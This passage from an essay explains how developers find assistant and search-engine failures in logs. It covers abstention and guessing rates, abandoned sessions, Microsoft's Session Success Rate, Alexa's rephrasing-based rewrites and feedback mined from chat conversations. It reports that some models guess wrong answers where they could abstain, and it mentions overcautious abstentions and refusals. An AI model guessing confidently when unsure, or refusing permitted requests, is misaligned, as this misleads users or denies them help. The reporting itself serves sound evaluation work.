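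The 1 per cent refusal rate for permitted requests is the figure to track, but calculating it requires an estimate of the total number of such requests, including those the model answered. It also leaves out most of the failures that users report, since few of them are refusals.

### Counting admissions of ignorance

Abstentions seem to be the most useful entries in the log because each one identifies a question the model could not answer. Whether their number is a reliable measure of the model's gaps depends on how often it guesses instead.

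*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that measures this. It consists of short factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The models cannot use search or any other tool, and their instructions are to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model grades the replies. For example, one question asks for the heating value of a certain kind of coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it isn't certain and would need to check a reliable source, the reply counts as "not attempted".

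From these grades the test derives a *hallucination rate*:

incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The name is a little misleading. The metric measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, so it is closer to a guessing rate. Correct answers are excluded, so it is not the share of all answers that are wrong. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* uses the same formula for the current 3,000-question version of the test.

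Leading models differ widely in how often they give a wrong answer when they fail to give a correct one. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts this rate at 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published three weeks earlier, puts it at 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. At these rates, if each model failed to answer 1,000 questions correctly, Astra would have given a wrong answer to 590 of them and Argon to 40. A log of admitted ignorance would then hold up to 410 entries for Astra and up to 960 for Argon. The true numbers would be somewhat lower, because some of these replies were partial answers like "25". Anyone comparing the two logs would conclude that Argon had more than twice as many gaps, even though Astra had misinformed the user almost fifteen times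 as often.

The comparison is not perfectly even. Astra ran at its maximum effort setting and Argon at "high". The two sets of 1,000 questions also differ, because each model fails on different questions, and Astra knows more of the answers to begin with. For three other results, Artificial Analysis published enough to work out what happens over the whole test, correct answers included:

| Per 1,000 questions | Correct | Wrong | Partial answer or abstention |
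|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | 480 | 21 | 499 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 580 | 46 | 374 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | about 650 | about 175 | about 175 |

The figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 are calculated from its hallucination rate of 50 per cent and its net score of 48, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

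Opus 5.5 would leave a log about a third as long as Argon's, partly because it knows more. It missed about 350 questions, compared with Argon's 520. If it had abstained as readily as Argon, its log would hold around 336 entries instead of 175. So about half of the difference between the two logs comes from Opus 5.5 knowing more, and the other half from its guessing more often. From Argon to Carbon, the last column falls by 125, a net result of 100 more correct answers and 25 more wrong ones. Someone who had only the logs could not work out either breakdown.

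The count can also mislead when compared over time. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI had cut its rate on an older version of the test from 92 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent with GPT-6 Astra, without losing accuracy. For every 1,000 questions that the model could not answer correctly, the largest possible number of abstentions therefore rose from 80 to 490. A manager at OpenAI who saw "I don't know" six times as often in the logs might well have mistaken this improvement for a fault.

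These figures do not predict what a real log would contain. The test's makers choose questions that are hard for current models, and most of what people ask is easier. Real users seldom tell a model to abstain when unsure, and a deployed assistant can often look up a fact it does not know. The direction of the bias should still be the same, because a model that guesses more will leave fewer signs of what it does not know.

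More abstention isn't always better. On the original test's overall score, a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth out of 36, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one. A wrong answer about the dose of a medicine surely deserves a larger penalty, but someone trying to remember the name of a film would probably be glad of a guess.

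A developer who wants to use abstentions to decide what to improve first needs to work out why the model abstained. Von Recum and colleagues cite a classification of unanswerable questions, which includes questions about the future, ambiguous questions and questions that rest on a false assumption. If a user asks whether he will sleep well next Tuesday, "I don't know" is the right answer, and more training data will not improve on it. Other abstentions may be overcautious. The same paper cites several studies in which models' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right, though these studies involved models from 2024 or earlier. The developer can check for overcaution by asking the question again and requiring a best guess. If the guesses are consistently correct, the model already had the fact and needs better judgement about when to use it.

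## Abandoned searches and conversations

*Abandonment* means that a user stops without clicking, replying or giving any other sign of the outcome. Unlike a refusal or an "I don't know", it leaves no text in the log for a developer to search for. Although abandonment alone doesn't show whether the answer helped, *TRACE* (2026) describes a system that treats it as a sign of dissatisfaction. The system searches conversations with AI agents for dissatisfied users, and sends a session for diagnosis if it ends abruptly or the user gives a thumbs-down.

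A thumbs-down is a judgement, though, and a departure only becomes one if three things are true:

1. The user really stopped, and did not carry on later or on another device.
2. The answer was the reason for stopping.
3. A satisfied user would have done something else, such as clicking on a result or saying thanks.

Researchers who study web search have found exceptions to all of these.

### Good abandonment

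Search engines learned to rank pages partly from clicks, so researchers usually took a search without a click as a bad sign. In *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009) named an exception, *good abandonment*, in which the user doesn't click because the results page already contains what they wanted. Someone who searches for the weather in New York and sees the forecast at the top of the page has no reason to click.

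The three Google researchers sampled 3,600 abandoned queries from one week of the company's logs in autumn 2008. The queries came from phones and PCs in the United States, Japan and China, and the users neither clicked on anything nor searched again within 24 hours. The researchers classed a query as *potentially* good if an ideal results page could have met the user's need, and *likely* good if Google's actual page seemed to have met it. A request to convert one dollar into pounds was both. A search for the taxi fare from LaGuardia airport into New York was only potentially good, because Google could have shown the fare but didn't.

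On phones, 54.8 per cent of abandoned queries were potentially good in the United States, 49.8 per cent in China and 32.3 per cent in Japan. The figures for PCs were 31.8, 23.3 and 19.0 per cent. Li and colleagues meant these as upper bounds, and counted ambiguous queries even if only one reading of the user's need would qualify. Google's results page clearly or possibly met the need for 70 per cent of the potentially good queries on phones and 56 per cent of those on PCs.

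The queries useful for finding gaps are those like the taxi fare, where the page could have shown the answer. They made up between 8 and 15 per cent of abandoned queries in each of the six samples. The upper bound has presumably risen since then. Li and colleagues judged that no results page could satisfy someone asking how to do well in a phone interview with Amazon, because the answer was too long to fit. A search engine that writes its own answers can now put a page of advice above the links.

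The main weakness is that nobody asked the users what they wanted. Li and colleagues admit this, and describe a search they would have misclassified. One of them was watching a basketball game and searched on his phone for "iupui", the initials of one of the teams. They would have classified this as a search for the university's website, and so as a bad abandonment, but he only wanted to know what the letters stood for, and the results page showed him.

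### Why people leave

Stamou and Efthimiadis (2009), in *Queries without Clicks*, did ask. For one day, 38 postgraduate computer science students filled in a short questionnaire after every search, saying whether they had clicked on anything and why. They recorded 908 queries, and 116 of them got no click. Converted from percentages into counts, the reasons were:

| Reason for not clicking | Queries |
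|---|---|
| Never meant to click (checking a spelling, looking for anything new, and so on) | 55 |
| Results seemed irrelevant | 38 |
| No results | 9 |
| Had already seen these results | 8 |
| Something interrupted the search | 6 |

Only the 47 searches with irrelevant results or none at all look like failures of the search engine, so a developer who counted all 116 as failures would have been right in about 41 per cent of cases. That share may not hold elsewhere, because these were unusual searchers or unusually deliberate searches. The students clicked in 87 per cent of their searches, while Stamou and Efthimiadis cite an estimate that nearly half of searches get no click.

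People may also misremember why they abandoned a search. *Leaving So Soon?* (2012) combined a survey of past searches with a method that asked people for their reason at the moment they abandoned one. One in five abandonments had nothing to do with satisfaction. Any scheme that sorts abandonments into good and bad has no category for these cases, such as a user who stops searching because their train has arrived.

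Whether a user seems to have given up depends on how long the analyst waits for another query. Suppose someone searches at eleven at night, clicks on nothing, and tries a better query at eight the next morning. By Li and colleagues' 24-hour rule, she has not abandoned the first query. An analyst who closes sessions after 30 minutes of inactivity would see two apparently unrelated sessions, the first of which ended without a click.

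### What people do before they leave

Researchers have tried to separate good abandonment from bad using signals that search engines can record besides clicks. *Dwell time*, the time a user spends on a page, is nearly useless for this by itself. In *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search*, Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues (2016) gave 60 people five small tasks to do on a phone, such as finding a celebrity's hair color, and asked how satisfied they were. They also paid people to judge several thousand abandoned queries from real logs. Total time on the results page had no significant correlation with satisfaction in either set.

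In *Behavior-Based Evaluation of Session Satisfaction*, a study from the Chinese search engine Baidu, Liu, Zheng and Jia (2018) explain that users leave quickly when the results are either terrible or excellent, and put in the most effort when the results are in between. The number of queries in a session rose with satisfaction from low to medium (a correlation of 0.235) and fell from medium to high (−0.246). Over all sessions the two trends mostly cancelled out, leaving a correlation of −0.119. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't You Click*, found a similar split in individual results. Their 18 participants rated 47 per cent of the results they did not click "not useful at all" and about 24 per cent "very useful", the next most common rating.

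The content on the screen during that time matters more. Williams and colleagues found that people who spent longer looking at a direct answer tended to be more satisfied. Those who spent longer on the ordinary results or swiped down the page tended to be less satisfied, in the case of swiping presumably because people swipe when the answer is not already in front of them. All of these correlations were weak, mostly between 0.05 and 0.3 in size.

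Mouse movements on a PC distinguish good abandoned searches from bad ones slightly better than chance. In *Query Abandonment Prediction with Recurrent Neural Models of Mouse Cursor Movements*, Brückner, Arapakis and Leiva (2020) trained neural networks on the cursor's path during 107 abandoned searches, 77 good and 30 bad. Users had spent similar amounts of time on the page in both groups. Given one search of each kind, the best model would identify the good one about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

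In the lab data of Williams and colleagues, the strongest single sign of whether a query had satisfied the user was whether the user then reworded it, with a correlation of −0.35. Part of this correlation is an artefact of the labelling. Participants rated whole tasks, so the researchers had to infer which queries had satisfied them, and they labelled every query before the last one as a failure. This made almost any reworded query a failure by definition.

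The opposite inference, that a user who leaves without rewording anything is satisfied, was right for 61 per cent of the abandoned queries in the lab, compared with 68 per cent for calling every one of them a failure. A model that combined rewording, swiping and reading time was 75 per cent accurate in the lab and 68 per cent accurate on the queries from real logs.

### Microsoft's Session Success Rate

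Search companies have long wanted success metrics that account for good abandonment. *Learning to Account for Good Abandonment in Search Success Metrics* (Khabsa, Crook and colleagues, 2016) was an early attempt. The need is greater now that search engines answer many queries with text from a language model. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, November 2026) presents the most thorough attempt so far, the *Session Success Rate*, which Microsoft uses.

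They began with human judges. The team closed each session after 30 minutes of inactivity and sampled sessions by type of device, length, and how common the queries were. They deliberately took too many mobile sessions and too many with several queries, because these are harder to interpret. Trained judges then went through each session, with the queries, clicks and timings in front of them and a video recording of the whole search, and decided whether each query and the session as a whole had succeeded. Every item got at least two judgements. The results for queries were:

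| | Succeeded | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked | 4,684 | 325 | 5,009 |
| Abandoned | 1,008 | 887 | 1,895 |
| All queries | 5,692 | 1,212 | 6,904 |

So 53.2 per cent of abandoned queries had succeeded, and 6.5 per cent of clicked queries had failed.

If a developer flagged every abandoned query in this sample as a failure, the flags would catch 887 of the 1,212 failures, a recall of 73 per cent, but only 47 per cent of the 1,895 flags would be correct. The method would miss the other 325 failures because the user clicked on something. An abandoned query was still about seven times as likely to have failed as a clicked one, so abandonment is a reasonable way to choose which sessions to read, though it doesn't reliably show what happened in them.

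None of these percentages describes Microsoft's actual traffic, because the sample contains too many sessions of some kinds. For example, if 30 per cent of hard sessions and 5 per cent of easy ones fail, and hard sessions are a fifth of the traffic, the true failure rate is 10 per cent, but a sample that is half hard sessions would show 17.5 per cent. Correcting for this means weighting each kind of session by its real share of traffic, which Hwang and colleagues do not publish. The 53.2 per cent could be too high or too low. Li and colleagues found more good abandonment on phones, so the extra mobile sessions may have raised the figure, while the extra sessions with several queries probably lowered it.

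#### How the score works

Judges can't watch millions of sessions, so the team trained a model to predict their verdicts from behavior that the search engine can record automatically. The model treats clicked and abandoned queries separately. A clicked query looks successful if the user stayed on the page they opened and did not go back and struggle to reword the query. An abandoned query looks successful if the user spent a meaningful amount of time on the results page, did not scroll down at once or scan deep into the list, and did not reword the query in a way that suggested difficulty. The model combines these signs, so a long stay counts differently when the user also scanned the whole page and tried again.

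The score for a session is the average of the predictions for its queries:

SSR = (*ŷ*₁ + *ŷ*₂ + … + *ŷ*ₙ) ÷ *n*

Here *n* is the number of queries and each *ŷ* is the model's prediction for one query. If *ŷ* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, a session with two failed queries and then a successful one scores one third. The team also tried counting a session as a success if any query succeeded, or if the last query did, but the average performed best.

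Since most queries succeed, a model that always predicted success would be right 82.4 per cent of the time and would never find a failure. Hwang and colleagues therefore rely mainly on *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of successes labelled correctly and the share of failures labelled correctly. Always predicting success scores 0.50. The new model scored 0.75 on all queries, 0.68 on whole sessions and 0.68 on abandoned queries.

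Microsoft's previous rule for abandoned queries scored 0.45, worse than random guessing. The rule must have been more elaborate than counting every abandonment as a failure, because that would score exactly 0.50.

A score of 0.68 is a real improvement, but it leaves many errors. If the model is equally good at recognising both outcomes, it would correctly flag about 603 of the 887 failed abandonments and wrongly flag about 323 of the 1,008 successful ones. About 65 per cent of its flags would be right, up from 47 per cent with the crude rule, but it would miss about 284 failures that the rule catches.

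A deeper limit, which Hwang and colleagues acknowledge, is that the judges inferred success from what they could see and never asked the user. If the man with the blood-pressure tablets had read a list of causes of insomnia on a results page and then closed it, a judge watching the video would probably have recorded a success. The model is trained on these judgments, so it would learn to count such cases as successes too.

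#### Testing the score in experiments

Microsoft mainly wants the score for *randomized experiments*, in which, for example, a random half of users gets a new version of the search engine and the rest keep the old one. If the model makes the same error about interrupted users in both groups, that error largely cancels out when the groups are compared.

The team checked the score against *Sessions per User*, which measures how often people come back to search again. In 12 experiments where return visits had changed significantly, the score moved significantly in the same direction in seven and in the opposite direction in one, and did not move significantly in the other four. It agreed in six of the seven experiments that changed the ranking or presentation of results, but in only one of the other five. Twelve experiments is a small number, and return visits are an imperfect measure of whether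 people found what they wanted.

Two further examples show why Microsoft wanted to measure good abandonment as well as clicks. In one, a new ranking model brought more clicks, but predicted good abandonment fell and the overall score did not change significantly. In the other, a click-based measure got worse while predicted good abandonment improved. Anyone going by clicks alone might have launched the first change and dropped the second. The team decided to investigate both further.

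Across about 4,000 other experiments, the score showed a statistically significant change around 2.5 times as often as Sessions per User did. This greater sensitivity lets Microsoft run more experiments on the same traffic, but it doesn't make the score more accurate, because a metric can also change often for reasons unrelated to satisfaction. For example, some new designs change how much people scroll whether or not they are satisfied. The team does not use the score when the change being tested affects whether it can collect the data the score needs.

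### Conversations that end in silence

Users of chat assistants rarely have anything to click. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) notes that people seldom open the links in a model's answer, and cites a figure of 1 to 3 per cent for users who ever press thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In search, a missing click at least distinguishes some queries from others. But nearly every chat ends with the user not replying to the last answer, including the roughly 59 per cent of WildChat conversations that stop after one exchange, so a system that treated all of those endings as failures would flag almost every conversation.

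Chang and colleagues tested whether reading behavior could help predict which answers people prefer. They recorded the mouse movements of 59 paid workers and tracked their eyes by webcam while the workers asked various models about topics of their choice. A model given only the text of two answers shown side by side predicted the worker's preference 55 per cent of the time, barely above chance. Adding mouse and gaze data raised this to 64 per cent. But the workers had to ask at least three questions and stay for at least 90 seconds, so nobody could leave early. They could also prefer one answer without finding either good enough.

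Their results also suggest that signals from web search won't transfer to chat unchanged. On a results page, scrolling is a mildly bad sign because the answer should be near the top. But a long chat answer doesn't fit in the window, so an interested reader has to scroll. A model trained on search behavior might well misclassify attentive readers as frustrated.

Another approach is to judge each answer by the user's next message. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) does this for programmers, counting "perfect, now add comments" as satisfaction and "no, that's wrong" as dissatisfaction. If the programmer moves to an unrelated question, the label is "cannot judge". *TRACE* treats an abrupt change of topic as a sign that the user gave up, although people also change topic when they have finished with the previous one. This approach cannot judge the last answer before a user leaves, because no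 message follows it.

#### Four programmers

Suppose four people ask an assistant for a script to rename their holiday photographs, and each gets the same script. The first copies it, runs it and is delighted. The second can't get it to work and gives up. The third is about to try it when her phone rings, and she never comes back. The fourth doesn't like the look of it and takes the question to a rival product. The stored text of all four conversations is identical. (Potts and Sudhof call one pattern of silent departure after a failure the "walkaway".)

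If the assistant has a copy button, the log could record who pressed it, but copying shows only that the user thought the answer was worth using for something. It would separate the first programmer from the third, but the second must also have copied the script to find out that it didn't work, and the fourth may have copied it to ask the rival what was wrong with it.

A coding agent that edits files directly leaves better evidence, because researchers can check whether the user kept its work. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to public logging. Of the code the agents wrote, 59.4 per cent ended up in a *commit*, a saved change to the project. The rest was rewritten or thrown away.

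The share of an agent's code that programmers keep can be a misleading measure of its quality. When the agent wrote nearly all the committed code, a style known as vibe coding, programmers kept 65.0 per cent of its output. When they wrote some of the code themselves, they kept 55.9 per cent. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher figure may reflect better work from the agent or less checking by the human. The second explanation is more worrying because their security scans found that vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 possible vulnerabilities per 1,000 added lines, compared with 0.15 for the mixed ones.

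Programmers can also stop an agent while it is working, which they did in 4.5 per cent of turns. The log records these interruptions, so they are more useful evidence than a user who simply stops replying. Baumann and colleagues read the 50 sessions with the lowest success ratings and found that one of the most common patterns was users stopping the agent and ending the session before it had delivered anything. Often the user must have been exasperated, but sometimes they may just have noticed a mistake in their own request.

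Programmers who give up quietly are the hardest to find. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,574 coding sessions and counted a breakdown only if the programmer objected to it in the conversation. It deliberately left out people who silently rejected the agent's work or fixed it by hand. Only 9.33 per cent of the 16,118 breakdowns it counted had a visible resolution. In the rest, the programmer may have repaired the code outside the chat, accepted it as it was or abandoned the task, and the conversation doesn't show which.

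Researchers may never see some abandoned sessions. Baumann and colleagues used an AI judge to rate the success of each session from 0 to 100, and the average was 73.2. They calculate that if 10 per cent of all sessions had been abandoned without being captured, and each deserved a zero, the true average would be 65.9. At 30 per cent it would be 51.2. This is a sensible worst case, but it assumes that every missing session failed. In a quarter of the captured sessions, the agent contributed none of the committed code, and many users only wanted something explained. If they closed the window after getting a clear explanation, the session succeeded.

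The developer might notice later that the programmer who went to a rival has left, if she stops coming back. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) lists a return the next day among the signals that a developer could train on, but chooses a heart emoji that users can attach to an answer, partly because hearts are correlated with longer-term measures such as whether users keep coming back. A return visit is weak evidence of whether a single conversation went well. The delighted programmer has no more photographs to rename and may not need the assistant for a month, while the one with the broken script may be back in the morning to try again. People who use several products will also return to all of them.

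Return visits become useful evidence in a randomized experiment, as they did at Microsoft. If users of one version come back less often than users of another, reasons unrelated to the model, such as a phone call or a finished holiday, are unlikely to explain the difference, because they should affect both groups about equally. The developer would learn that the version had driven users away, but not which answers were responsible.

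The most direct remedy is to ask a random sample of people why they are leaving, as *Leaving So Soon?* did for search. A single question would distinguish all four programmers if they answered it. But the third and fourth might not answer, because one has walked away from her computer and the other is using another company's product.

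## Rephrasing, correction and complaint

Many users who notice a failure stay and reword the request, correct the model, ask for what is missing, or complain. A *visible failure* is one that the user reacts to in the record. It gives a developer more information than a silent exit, because users often explain in their next message what they think went wrong. But people also reword, correct and complain when the system has done nothing wrong.

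### Struggling and exploring

*Reformulation* means asking for the same thing again in other words. In a search log it is easy to confuse with curiosity, because someone who can't find a fact and someone who is reading around a subject both send several related queries and open several pages. In *Struggling or Exploring?*, Hassan, White and colleagues (2014) set out to tell the two apart. They call a session *struggling* when the user has difficulty finding the information they need, and *exploring* when the user is learning about a subject with many sides and no single answer.

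Their examples come from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. One user kept returning to the same question, with three of four queries asking whether tax software works for more than one year. Another moved between parts of a subject, starting with "career development advice", moving on to articles about employment issues, and ending with "what is a resume".

Hassan and colleagues took four weeks of Bing logs from March 2013. They kept runs of at least three different queries that came no more than ten minutes apart and shared a word or some of their results. Paid judges labelled 3,000 of these runs as struggling, exploring, or exploring with some struggle. Odijk, White and colleagues (2015) report in *Struggling and Success in Web Search* that searchers seemed to be struggling in 60 per cent of long sessions, so a developer who treated every long session as a failed search would be wrong about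 many of the other 40 per cent.

A search that starts badly can still succeed. Odijk and colleagues collected nearly 7.5 million search tasks from one week in June 2014 in which the first two queries led to no clicks, or only to page visits of under ten seconds. About 40 per cent ended with the user opening a page and doing nothing else for at least 30 seconds, which the researchers took as success, although this measure would also count someone who opened the last page and gave up. One person who wanted to watch golf typed "us open", then "us open golf", then a query with the wrong year. The fourth attempt, "watch us open live streaming", led to a page with the broadcast.

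Sessions in which rephrasing works are probably more useful to a developer than those that end in failure, because the log contains both the wording that failed and a wording that worked.

### How Alexa learned from its customers' rephrasings

Amazon built a system on that idea for its voice assistant, Alexa, and Ponnusamy, Roshan Ghias and colleagues (2019), in *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents*, describe how it worked. Suppose a customer asks for the band Imagine Dragons, and Alexa hears "play maj and dragons" and replies that it can't find the artist. Some customers give up, some ask for pop music instead, and some repeat the name more clearly. The system looked for later requests that tended to rescue earlier ones:

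1. It divided three months of anonymised logs from millions of customers into sessions, with no more than 45 seconds between one request and the next.
2. It replaced each request with Alexa's interpretation of it, such as "play music, album name: despicable me", so that different wordings of the same request counted together.
3. It marked each session as a failure if the customer ended it by saying "stop", or left after Alexa had failed to carry out the request. Every other session counted as a success.
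4. It counted how often each request followed each other request, and how often each one led straight to success or failure.
5. For each original request *s*, it gave every later request *t* a score:

score of *t* = chance of getting from *s* to *t* × chance of success right after *t*

If the best score was higher than the original request's own chance of success, the system chose that later request as the rewrite.

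Suppose 100 customers make a request that Alexa transcribes as "play maj and dragons", which never succeeds. Sixty of them next say "play imagine dragons", which succeeds 90 per cent of the time, so that rephrasing scores 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Ten ask for pop music, which always succeeds, so that request scores 0.10. The other thirty give up. Because "play imagine dragons" has the highest score, Alexa silently substitutes it whenever it transcribes a request as "play maj and dragons".

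Alexa's rewriting system updated its list of rewrites every day, and a separate check removed those that failed more often than the original wording. Of 5,679 rewrites labelled by hand, 93.4 per cent were accurate. In a randomized experiment lasting over two weeks, rewriting cut the failure rate by more than 30 per cent, apparently among the requests it changed and not across all of Alexa's traffic. Three months after launch, rewrites that clearly helped outnumbered those that clearly hurt by 11.8 to 1. The team detected failures by applying a model to the customer's words and Alexa's response, not by asking customers.

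In one bad rewrite, the system changed "play carter five by lil wayne" into a request for *Carter Four*, a different album. Ponnusamy and colleagues explain that the logs may include a period when the original request often failed, so people asked for something similar. The system would then have mistaken the album customers settled for as the one they meant.

A second problem was that the system could drop a rewrite because it worked. Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI*, give the example of customers who want the song "Team" by Lorde, but Alexa transcribes their request as "play theme". After the system learns the right rewrite, customers get their song and stop rephrasing. The new logs then show "play theme" succeeding, so the system drops the rewrite as unnecessary. The failures return, customers start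 rephrasing again, and the cycle repeats.

Recording every rewrite as if the customer had said it causes the opposite error, because a bad rewrite then makes a good request look faulty. The team compared results with and without each rewrite and weighted the rewrite accordingly, which reduced failures by up to 31 per cent relative to the older method. Any developer who patches a model and keeps learning from its logs needs a similar precaution, because a successful patch removes the complaints that justified it.

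Alexa was an easy case for two reasons. Customers know within seconds if the wrong song is playing, so if they don't complain, that is decent evidence that the request succeeded. In a chat, the man who gave up coffee when his tablets may have been keeping him awake would also have counted as a success, because he didn't complain. Millions of people also ask Alexa for the same songs in the same few words, whereas long chat messages rarely repeat closely enough for anyone to count what users did next.

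### Finding feedback in chat messages

Users of chat assistants can at least explain themselves. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sort their reactions into five kinds. A user who has just received a script to rename holiday photographs might respond with any of these:

- *Rephrasing*: "Rename the files using the date each photo was taken."
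- *Correction*: "No, I wanted the date first and then the place."
- *Objection without a correction*: "That's wrong."
- *Request for clarification*: "Are you sure this keeps the originals?"
- *Praise*: "Great, thank you!"

Anger has no category of its own. A user who swears at the model and one who politely writes "that's incorrect" would both fall under objections, so the label doesn't show how strongly the user feels.

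One of the researchers read the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations with 25 models. Of the 223 that were in English and not offensive, 77 contained feedback. The 101 instances of feedback were 37 rephrasings, 24 requests for clarification, 18 corrections, 13 objections and 9 cases of praise. Praise may be rare because, unlike a correction, it won't get the user a better answer.

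To find feedback automatically, the team gave a language model the five definitions and had it copy out the relevant words from each conversation and name their category. A program then checked that the words occurred in one of the user's messages. On the hand-labelled conversations, the model flagged 134 passages, of which 58 were correct, giving a precision of 43 per cent and a recall of 58 per cent. It chose the right category for only 38 of those 58. Many of the false alarms were debatable, such as a follow-up question from a user who had asked how the model worked and then asked if they could make one on their own computer. The method produced 173,859 examples from the whole collection, but at the same precision only about 75,000 of them would be real.

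*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) based its definitions of satisfaction and dissatisfaction on users' ratings. GPT-4 had compared conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and listed typical signs of each. The signs of dissatisfaction include a request for revision, a complaint about a factual error, and an unrealistic expectation, which may not be the model's fault. Applying these lists to 148,715 multi-turn conversations from WildChat identified dissatisfaction in 13,582 and satisfaction in 5,447, together about 13 per cent of the conversations.

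In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) got a very different result from the same source. They read 34 randomly chosen WildChat conversations and labelled every message after the first. In 30 of the 34, the user's second message contained feedback. The sample is tiny, but most of the difference must come from how they define feedback. They count "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as negative feedback, because it implies that the first plot fell short. By that standard, nearly every longer conversation contains a complaint, including many in which the user was building on a good answer.

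AI judges also miss much of the feedback that people find. With an improved prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini detected 36 per cent of the feedback in these fully labelled conversations, and 61 per cent of its flags were correct. Current models should do better, but part of the difficulty is in the task itself. When two of the researchers labelled the same conversations, their agreement on the exact category was 0.60 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

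### Whether the feedback helps

Early results from using this feedback were promising. Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained three small models on 8,448 answers that users had praised, and a human judge preferred the trained models' answers to the original models' in 69 to 81.5 per cent of comparisons. But the original models had not been trained as assistants, so training on almost any collection of reasonable chat answers might have improved them.

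Liu and colleagues took requests whose answers had drawn negative feedback and had GPT-4o-mini answer each one again, once from scratch and once with the user's feedback. They then trained two small models on the new answers. On a benchmark of 80 short questions, training on the answers written with feedback gave better results than training on those written from scratch in three of four comparisons, and about the same in the fourth. On a benchmark of longer and more complex requests, it gave worse results in all four. They suggest that learning to guess at unspoken wishes may make a model worse at following clear instructions.

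Don-Yehiya's team replied the following year that the fault lay largely in the scoring, which Liu and colleagues had left to AI models. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in 2,000 answers to difficult questions. One example of such an error is a database command that should delete inactive accounts but has lost its condition, so that it deletes every account. Two models then tried to improve each answer, with and without simulated user feedback:

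| Share of planted errors fixed | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model | 42.7% | 77.9% |

The feedback clearly helped, but a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, often missed the difference when it compared Gemini 3 Flash's attempts with and without feedback. When only the attempt with feedback had fixed the error, Gemini 3.1 Pro picked it 54.6 per cent of the time. On real conversations, the figure was 34 per cent.

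The result for planted errors is fairly convincing, because human checkers largely agreed with the automatic verdicts on which errors had been fixed (a kappa of 0.81). For real conversations, kappa was only 0.24, so some of the judge's apparent mistakes may be cases where the supposedly better answer hadn't solved the problem. The study trained no models, so it doesn't overturn Liu and colleagues' training results, but it does show that their scoring method could have hidden a benefit.

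In a further experiment, Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs of answers from a smaller model, where only one answer in each pair had fixed a planted error. It chose correctly 87.7 per cent of the time when it had been able to fix the same error unaided, but 72.2 per cent when it had needed feedback. A model used to check whether users' complaints are justified is therefore more likely to dismiss valid complaints about its own blind spots.

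A complaint is more useful when it explains how to fix the error. Such feedback raised the smaller model's success rate by more than 30 percentage points, compared with about 10 for feedback that only stated that something was wrong. Some feedback applies only to the person who gave it. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan, the developer shouldn't make every pasta recipe vegan. An AI filter classified only 47.9 per cent of the real feedback as something that should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and a human reviewer agreed with 86 per cent of a sample of its classifications.

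### Asking users what they wanted

All of these methods rely on guessing the user's goal from the conversation. Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) asked users for it directly in *MonitrLLM*. They built a browser extension with a short form where users describe a ChatGPT conversation, its purpose and how it went, rate it from 1 to 5, and attach a link to the full text. Over two weeks, 25 students at an American university submitted 194 usable reports. Two researchers read each student's notes first and then the conversation. They recorded a failure only if the notes or the rating showed that the student had not got what they wanted.

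They counted 45 failures:

| Type of failure | Number | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreted the request | 15 | 2.80 |
| Dissatisfied, cause unclear | 11 | 3.18 |
| Repeated attempts never reached a usable result | 10 | 2.60 |
| Factual error or invention | 7 | 3.57 |
| Refusal or inability | 1 | 4.00 |
| Missing or inadequate sources | 1 | 4.00 |

Only one failure in 45 was a refusal or a statement of inability, so a developer who searched these conversations for "I can't" would have missed nearly all the failures. In a larger sample, Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up less than 3 per cent of answers and were no more common before negative feedback than elsewhere. The most frequent failure in the students' reports was answering a different question from the one intended, which Taylor's librarians tried to prevent by interviewing people before searching.

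Most of the failures could be recognised only by reading the student's note alongside the conversation. One student exchanged 16 follow-up messages with ChatGPT and rated it 4 out of 5. The conversation looked productive, but in the note the student described the answers as "helpful, but wasn't accurate about 10% of the time". The count of seven factual errors is a minimum because students could report only the errors they noticed.

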